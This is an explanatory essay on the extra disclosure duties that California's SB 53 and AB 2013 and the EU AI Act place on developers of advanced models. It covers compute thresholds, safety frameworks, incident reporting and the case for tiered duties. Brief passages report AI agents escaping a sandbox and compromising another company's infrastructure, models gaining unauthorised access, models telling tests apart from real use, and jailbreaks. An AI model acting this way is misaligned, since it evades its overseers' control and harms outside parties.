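# Extra disclosure duties for developers of advanced AI models

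## What must every AI developer disclose, and what counts as an advanced model?

AI disclosure laws require companies that build AI models to disclose what data went into a model, what it can do, and which dangers they looked for. The European Union and California both have such laws in force, and both require more disclosure from developers of the most capable models than from other developers. The EU's duties for model developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and California's law for frontier developers took effect in January 2026.

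Suppose there are two hypothetical companies. The first trains a text model with 8 billion parameters, offers it to customers in California and Europe, and earns a few million dollars a year. The second earns billions and offers a frontier model, which is a model at or near the highest level of capability. California law defines this as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In December 2026, the two companies have the following disclosure duties.

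| Who receives it | The small-model company | The frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| The public, under Californian law | A summary of training data | A summary of training data, a safety framework, and a model report with each new frontier model |
| The public, under EU law | A summary of training content | A summary of training content |
| Authorities and business customers | In the EU, technical documentation on request and a separate set of documents for firms that build on the model | The same, plus notice to the European Commission that the model has crossed a threshold, reports of serious incidents, and confidential summaries for California of risks from internal use |

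A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does. A model report describes one model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Both companies have the baseline duties listed in the small company's column, and anything only the frontier company must supply is an additional duty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties under EU law. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became the state's frontier law, sets out most of the duties under California law.

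### Models, training and release

The models in question are foundation models, which SB 53 defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. One such model may underlie a chatbot, a coding tool and a translation service sold by three different firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned in 2024, stresses how much data and computing power these models use, and notes that the EU calls them general-purpose AI models.

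A foundation model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds it text split into tokens (short words or fragments of words), has it predict each next token, and slightly adjusts the parameters after every batch to improve the predictions. Shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, then teach it to follow instructions or do a particular kind of work.

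The disclosure laws mostly apply when a company releases a model, either as an online service or by letting people download its parameters. A company can also keep a model for its own staff to use, which is called internal deployment. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and it requires the developer to publish the model report before or when it does so. A Californian company can therefore use a finished model internally for months before it has to publish a report.

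Duties under EU law depend on a similar event, "placing on the market", which the Act defines as first making a model available on the Union market. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before that point, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Commission interprets the phrase to include some internal use. A model used only for a company's internal processes can count if those processes are essential to a product the company sells or affect the rights of people in the Union.

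### Counting operations

Both laws sort models partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The computer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction about the token. It then performs about four more to work out how to correct each parameter.

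Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and imposes extra duties. But it is about a quarter of California's threshold of 10^26, so the model does not count as a frontier model there. To reach California's threshold without adding parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens.

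If the small company from the opening trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, it used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, one-fiftieth of what the 200-billion-parameter model required.

The formula is only an estimate. It fits models that use every parameter on every token, but many recent designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those only the active parameters should be counted. It also leaves out later rounds of training unless someone adds them, whereas the EU's 10^25 threshold refers to the cumulative amount of compute. Developers can consult their own records, but outsiders usually have to guess one or both of the inputs. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools", and whether compute is a good one is disputed.

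### California's baseline: training data

California's disclosure rule for all generative AI developers covers only training data. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, requires them to post documentation of that data on their websites before making a system available to Californians, whether or not users pay. A system is generative if it can produce text, images, video, audio or similar content that resembles its training material. The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the rule also covers systems released since the start of 2022.

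The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets covering twelve points, none of which concerns the system's capabilities or risks. The developer must state the datasets' sources or owners, whether it bought or licensed them, and when the data was collected. It must also give the number of data points (a range will do) and their types, and state whether the datasets contain personal information, aggregate information about consumers, or material under copyright, trademark or patent. Finally, it must explain how the data serves the system's purpose, describe any cleaning or processing and the reason for it, give the dates the data was first used, and state whether it used synthetic (machine-generated) data.

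The law defines "developer" broadly, covering people, companies and government agencies, including anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes how the system works or performs. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, those that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the text has no company-size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone can download. A 2025 housekeeping bill re-enacted the section, and the copy in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* has the same twelve points and exemptions.

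OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources: public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. An illustrator who wonders whether a particular drawing was used to train a model may find only the name of a dataset and a range of years to check. The statute does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

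xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over AB 2013, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block enforcement while the case proceeds, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that ruling on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The disclosure duty remains in effect in the meantime. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

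### The EU's baseline: Article 53

The EU requires developers to disclose more than California does, but makes less of it public. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 53 of the AI Act as amended in July 2026. The article applies to "providers", the companies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Providers must write technical documentation and keep it current, covering the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption. They must give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, only when the Office asks for it.

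The provider must also give a second set of documents, without waiting for a request, to downstream firms that build the model into their own products. These documents describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data, so that a firm building, say, a recruitment tool can understand the model's limits and meet its own obligations under the Act. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs by rights holders who don't want their work mined for data. Finally, it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. The summary is the only one of these four items that Article 53 expressly requires the provider to make public.

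Whether a developer counts as a provider of a general-purpose model depends on a second, much lower compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission considers this typical of the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size reaches 10^23 operations only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, while the small company's 8-billion-parameter model reaches it after about two trillion.

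The figure is only a guide. A model above it may fall outside the rules if it can't competently do a wide range of tasks, and a model below it may be covered if it can. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The baseline tier was meant to apply widely. When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

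The EU's rules spare most firms that adapt somebody else's model. A firm that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 200-billion-parameter example, that threshold would be 8 × 10^24 operations. Even then, the firm has to document only its own changes. California has no such threshold, so a modest fine-tuning job that noticeably improves a public chatbot can trigger AB 2013 without triggering the EU's rules.

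Open-source developers are also exempt from some duties. If the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and the parameters, architecture and usage information are public, the provider may skip the technical documentation and the downstream documents. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption ends once a model counts as a systemic-risk model, the EU's top tier.

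The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends no article between 50 and 56. Its change to Article 56 revises how the Commission assesses the codes of practice that companies may follow to show compliance. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, likewise found no suspension or delay of the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

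### Model cards, audits and licences

Developers were writing these documents before any legislature required them. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the "model card", a page or two accompanying a trained model that gives its intended uses and its measured performance, broken down by demographic group where that mattered. Makers of large language models expanded the idea into "system cards", which can run to hundreds of pages and cover hazards the original proposal did not consider, such as help with building weapons. Under SB 53, a company can meet its duty to publish a report by putting the required information in a system card or model card.

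A model card is a disclosure because it normally contains the developer's account of its own tests. People often confuse disclosure with testing, auditing and licensing. Testing means finding out what a model does. In an audit, someone independent of the developer checks its claims or conduct against a standard. Licensing means that a company needs official permission before it may train or release a model. None of the baseline duties requires such permission, and AB 2013 does not require a developer to test anything.

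SB 53 is a fairly pure disclosure law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies publish, but requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition. EU law combines disclosure with testing, requiring providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and document the evaluations.

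California has since returned to auditing in separate legislation, enacting AB 1405 and SB 813 in its 2026 session. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the laws create a state-recognised framework for AI audits, with independent verification organisations, and put California alongside Connecticut and Virginia. Bommasani and colleagues had argued for a similar "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to clear standards and independent parties can check the safety claims in it.

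## Why might developers of advanced models owe more information?

Defenders of the extra duties make five main arguments. Most appear in the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which followed Governor Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter frontier AI bill. According to its text, SB 53 draws on the report's principles.

### Harm to outsiders

The most capable models could contribute to very large harms, and many of the victims would be people who never used these models. Anyone who exposes others to a serious risk owes them information about it. A frontier developer therefore owes the public more information than the maker of a less capable chatbot, whose failures mostly affect its own users.

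Legislators had large-scale harm in mind when they wrote SB 53. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or in causing over $1 billion in damage (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). It covers several routes to such harm, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control.

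The evidence for harm on that scale is indirect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models would give such help. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. They advised policymakers to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

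There is firmer evidence that outsiders can be harmed. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm was far less severe than fifty deaths, but it fell on another company.

Even if both premises hold, disclosure may not be what outsiders need. A smoker who reads a warning can quit, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals can't opt out of society-wide effects once companies have deployed a model widely. Information helps outsiders mainly through someone who can act for them, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature. Liability or insurance would also make developers consider the harm they might do to others.

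### What only the developer knows

A developer has its training records and the test results it chose not to publish, and it knows how its staff use unreleased models. Regulators, customers and researchers make decisions that depend on this information but can't get it by questioning a public chatbot, so the developer should have to disclose it.

The information gap is widest for internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do, or how companies use them. Even a regulator that can demand documents has to know whom to ask and what to ask about.

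But every company knows more about its product than its customers do, including the small company with the 8-billion-parameter model. Private knowledge justifies extra duties for developers of advanced models only if the hidden facts matter more at the frontier, so this argument depends on the one about severe harm. The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer's own tests could miss a dangerous capability. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want outside evaluators as well, who are more numerous, more varied and more independent of the company. Many companies' terms of service deter them, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for independent testing.

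Bommasani and colleagues' main historical examples are tobacco and oil. By the 1950s, independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. "Doubt is our product", one executive wrote. The companies lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packets instead of a stronger one, and got it in 1966. Weaker federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts. Lawsuits eventually made the internal evidence public, and a 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

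A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and described a 25% increase in its concentration by 2000 as realistic. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI companies share these motives. Some commenters on their draft went further, arguing that AI companies are more cooperative because they publish safety reports, release model parameters and invite outsiders to attack their systems. The cases also differ in how much outsiders knew. Independent scientists had reached the same conclusions about smoking and the climate, and the companies delayed action largely by disputing public evidence. There may be no outside study of an unreleased AI model. The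 two histories are therefore better evidence for independent checking than for disclosure alone. The oil case does resemble AI in another way, because governments had to judge a forecast of harm before the harm arrived.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to those risks.

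Disclosure is supposed to ease the dilemma because it produces evidence, it costs less than detailed safety rules, and legislators can revise the requirements as they learn. On this argument, governments should require disclosure first and use the results to decide what else is needed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make a version of this argument and propose 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying risks. They warn that demanding too much proof before acting was a delaying tactic in the tobacco and fossil-fuel debates.

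The California report's "trust but verify" approach is based on this reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) adds that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and has government bodies check them. Some contributors to this work have since joined the companies it concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and contributed to the 2026 one, now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the 2026 report, is at OpenAI.

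The idea has support well beyond that group. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while giving the state data. Bullock (2026), a lawyer at LawAI, argues that reporting requirements and transparency mandates can improve security without significantly hindering innovation. *Radical Optionality* states the argument's assumptions, which include a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and deep uncertainty about what such systems could do. Readers who think change on that scale is unlikely have less reason to accept even a small burden now.

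The weakest premise is that disclosure produces useful evidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that rules on training data imply several protections, but the disclosures they require are not enough to provide them. The Reason Foundation worries that SB 53's quarterly risk summaries, due even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless the state analyses them. A disclosure law could also become an excuse to delay each new proposal until another year of reports has come in. In response, Bommasani and colleagues call for a concrete plan, made in advance, for analysing the information and basing decisions on it.

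Bommasani and colleagues' history of the internet supports acting early, before a technology's design becomes hard to change. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who wanted to count the machines on the internet, released a program that copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and the underlying weaknesses stayed in the design. This history gives less support to disclosure, since the warnings were already in print and nobody had acted on them. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI developers, unlike the internet's designers, can test systems in isolation and have more control over deployment. The containment failures of 2026 make that difference look smaller.

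Bommasani and colleagues also cite three cases in which industries continued to function under regulation. American pesticide regulators review toxicity studies but allow emergency exemptions to protect harvests. Building codes specify details as small as the height of a stair, and houses still get built. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. These cases show that an industry can prosper under regulation, but they all involve rules about the product itself, so they don't show that disclosure should come first. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments can enforce such rules within their borders and that drivers benefit personally from wearing seat belts, both of which are less true of AI. Some commenters on the draft objected that its cases were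 mostly policy successes. The objection is fair, because legislators can't learn from a set of successes how often early rules go wrong.

### Early warning

New capabilities tend to appear first in the most capable models, and other developers reach them later with less money and computing power. If the first developer reports what it has found, security teams, governments and rival companies have time to prepare. Its report is therefore more useful to others than a similar report from a company that is catching up.

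In cybersecurity, for example, Google had reported by June 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an internal alert threshold for help with serious cyberattacks, and that a revised version might reach the critical level within months. By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues could point to models that had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Google's warning was useful, but it was voluntary, and the later incidents weren't confined to Google's models. Models from different developers can also share weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, often work on several of them.

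A report on an advanced model gives warning only for a limited time, because other developers may soon be able to build a similar model with less computing. The Reason Foundation says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that pace, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take half as many 16 months later, and a developer below California's threshold could then build it. If a company uses a new model internally for months before releasing it, much of the warning time will have passed before anyone reads a report published on release day.

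### Few companies, able to pay

There are few frontier developers, and most have the money and staff to write reports. They already produce much of the information for their own use. Duties limited to them would therefore add little cost and exempt start-ups. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which suggests that the paperwork is manageable.

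This argument answers the objection that disclosure is burdensome, but it isn't a reason to require disclosure. A rich company with a harmless product doesn't owe anyone a safety framework. Wealth is also an unreliable guide to capability. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a small organisation can build a powerful and influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic may seem small if the law measures size by number of employees. American banking law applies heightened scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, but a bank's size is part of the danger, because the failure of a very large bank can spread. An AI developer's revenue is a better measure of what it can afford than of what its model can do.

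### Danger without size

SB 1047 would have gone well beyond disclosure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to switch off models they controlled and submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

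Later tests partly support his view. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that DeepSeek's autumn 2025 models fell below SB 53's compute threshold. Yet the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier than comparable American models to jailbreak and to hijack (redirect with instructions planted in material the model reads). A less capable model with poor safeguards can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help.

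Defenders of a higher tier can reply that it is meant to identify the models most likely to bring new dangers, not to guarantee that the rest are safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued differently in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it, and follow it. Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". A year later he signed SB 53, which still separates models by size but drops SB 1047's liability and shutdown provisions. This suggests that he objected at least partly to what SB 1047 required of companies.

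His objection does show that a higher tier shouldn't serve as a list of the dangerous models. It also shows a gap in the baseline, because a developer below the frontier can comply with AB 2013 without revealing that its model is easy to hijack.

A related objection is that most of the harm people suffer today comes from ordinary systems. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, though nobody has good data on how common they are. Scammers don't need the most advanced models. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI, industry by industry. That seems right for fraud or biased hiring, since the law can deal directly with whoever misused the system. It works less well when the danger arises inside a developer's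 test environment, before any industry uses the system. Governments can also use both approaches. In his veto message, Newsom noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

### Entrenching the leaders

Some critics fear that frontier rules will protect the companies that already lead, because compliance costs weigh most on small rivals. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn against burdens that favour incumbents. The usual answer is to tier the duties. Under SB 53, a start-up with little revenue avoids most of the duties that apply to its largest competitors. Costs that fall only on the leaders are unlikely to shut smaller companies out, although a company nearing the threshold may hesitate to cross it.

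Another version concerns companies that propose the rules they would have to follow. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed disclosure duties for only the largest developers, with possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. Anthropic described the safety framework it wanted the law to require as akin to its existing policy. Such a rule requires little new from the company that proposes it and may set the standard at what the leading companies already do.

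That concern grew in October 2026, when *Politico* published a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The draft would have overridden state frontier laws, including SB 53, without ever allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. The worry here is mainly that weak duties will become permanent, as with the warning on cigarette packets, and less that rivals can't enter the market. Exempting small companies would not prevent this. Legislators would need to keep the power to strengthen the duties, and to hear from people outside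 the companies subject to them.

### Is voluntary disclosure enough?

Most of the 12 companies with safety frameworks wrote them without being legally required to. If companies already publish, a mandate may only add legal work and paperwork. Competition could also encourage openness, since a developer with good test results has a strong reason to publicize them.

Voluntary disclosure shows that publishing is feasible, but a developer with bad results has an incentive to withhold them, and those are the results outsiders most need. Voluntary practice has also been patchy. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. Anthropic argued for a mandate in its 2025 proposal partly because companies could withdraw voluntary disclosures as their models become more powerful. A law can also hold developers to what they publish.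 SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for false or misleading statements.

### To the public, or only to government?

The argument from harm to outsiders supports public disclosure, because people can't vote or campaign about a risk that only officials know about. Under this argument, developers would owe the public a plain account of the dangers and safeguards, but not the details of every test. Early warnings also need to reach a wide audience. Specific flaws are an exception, because publishing one before it is fixed helps attackers. Bommasani and colleagues would first tell those who can fix it.

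Strictly speaking, the evidence dilemma requires disclosure only to government, because it concerns what policymakers need to know. Publication can still improve the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues observe that journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harms, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that better reporting by frontier developers would help researchers study the risks. The argument from private knowledge supports giving each fact to whoever needs it to make a decision. For security weaknesses and unreleased models, that is usually a regulator or a vetted evaluator. The argument from ability to pay also favours confidential channels for trade secrets, because disclosing them costs a company more when its rivals can read them.

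Publication could also speed up competition between developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes this risk for openness about how companies use AI in their own research, but considers it minimal because regulators and third parties would be better able to oversee safety practices. That is a good reason to inform regulators and third parties, but it doesn't show that competitors should see the same material. Under SB 53, summaries of risk from internal use go to a state office in confidence.

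## What does EU law add for the most capable models?

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that could come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Besides meeting all the baseline duties, these providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and tampering. Most of what they write goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

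### Crossing the threshold

Training the 200-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Each token needs about 1.2 × 10^12 operations, so training passes 10^25 after roughly 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over 40% of the way through. From then on, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it therefore counts as a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated as of July 2026, keeps the threshold at 10^25 but requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

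The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Providers usually learn this before they cross it because, as the Act explains in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power in advance. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. If a company settles on 1 March a training plan that will take its model past 10^25 operations, its notice is due by 15 March, even if the model won't reach that figure until summer.

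The provider can use the notice to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a company whose expensive training run went badly could submit poor benchmark results. The provider must prove its case, and if the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the model stays in the top tier. The additional duties apply while the Commission decides.

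### Designation below the threshold

The Commission may also place a model trained with less compute in the top tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on seven criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024). Three cover the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and training compute (or a proxy such as cost or energy use). Two cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, including unusual ones such as biological sequences, and its benchmark results, with attention to autonomy and access to tools. The last two cover its reach among businesses and individual users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

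Even with that presumption, the Commission must weigh the other criteria and decide whether a model belongs in the top tier. But the presumption means that a cheap, widely used model could qualify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives reach and scaffolding (software built around a model to extend what it can do) as reasons why a less advanced model might pose systemic risk.

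The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, but only with new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

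### What Article 55 requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four additional duties:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including risks that stem from the model's development.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
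- Keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

Only the third is mainly a duty to disclose. The others produce records that the AI Office can ask to see, and the provider must include its evaluation methods and results in its technical documentation. Article 55 itself does not require providers to publish anything, and authorities must keep confidential any information they obtain under it.

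The article also doesn't specify which tests to run or what counts as "without undue delay". Until the EU adopts formal technical standards, a provider can follow an approved code of practice to show that it complies, or persuade the Commission that another method is adequate.

### The safety framework and the model report

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published in July 2025. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of systemic-risk models and expands Article 55 into ten detailed commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look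 for other risks.

The safety framework covers the company's general approach. For each risk, it defines tiers of severity, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explains why the company would find a given level acceptable. It describes the safeguards needed at each tier and gives the company's estimate of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It also states which points in development trigger further tests, who in the company is responsible, and whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead.

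The model report applies that approach to one model. In it, the company must describe the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and expected uses. It must also justify releasing the model by explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, what the safety margin is, and what would make that reasoning fail. The report must include evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see more than a score. The company must also attach reports from independent outside evaluators or explain why there are none.

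| Document | When a signatory must supply it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Within two weeks of crossing 10^25 or learning that the model will | No, though the Commission must list the model |
| Safety framework | Complete within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days of completion | A summary, if needed |
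| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company supplies an interim report | A summary, if needed |
| Updated model report | After material changes, and generally every six months for the company's most capable models | A summary, if needed |
| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | No |

The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

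The AI Office receives the framework and the model report in full, except where national security law requires redactions. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a model report must at least describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, a model it has already assessed. If a summary is missing, people outside the AI Office therefore can't tell whether the signatory breached its duty to publish or judged that publication was unnecessary.

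### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, had more than two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

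Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt a company from Article 55. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a non-signatory compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that a non-signatory may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. This gives companies a practical reason to sign, but a non-signatory isn't bound by the Code's deadlines. Meta, which didn't sign, must report serious incidents without undue delay, for example, but isn't bound by the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

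### Open models and modified models

An open-source developer whose model enters the top tier loses its relief from the baseline duties and, if it is based outside the EU, must appoint a representative there. It must also meet all four Article 55 duties.

The Code makes some allowance for open models on security. Signatories have to protect a model's parameters only until they make them available for download, because anyone can copy them after that. Risk assessment is harder to adapt to open models. The developer of an online service can add a filter or withdraw a model that proves dangerous, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The assessment before release therefore matters more for open models.

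Firms that modify somebody else's model rarely enter the top tier, because few use more than a third of the original's training compute, the threshold set by the European Commission. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the firm doesn't know its training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties itself. A firm could therefore strip the safeguards from an open model with a small amount of fine-tuning and not have to report on the result.

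### Enforcement since August 2026

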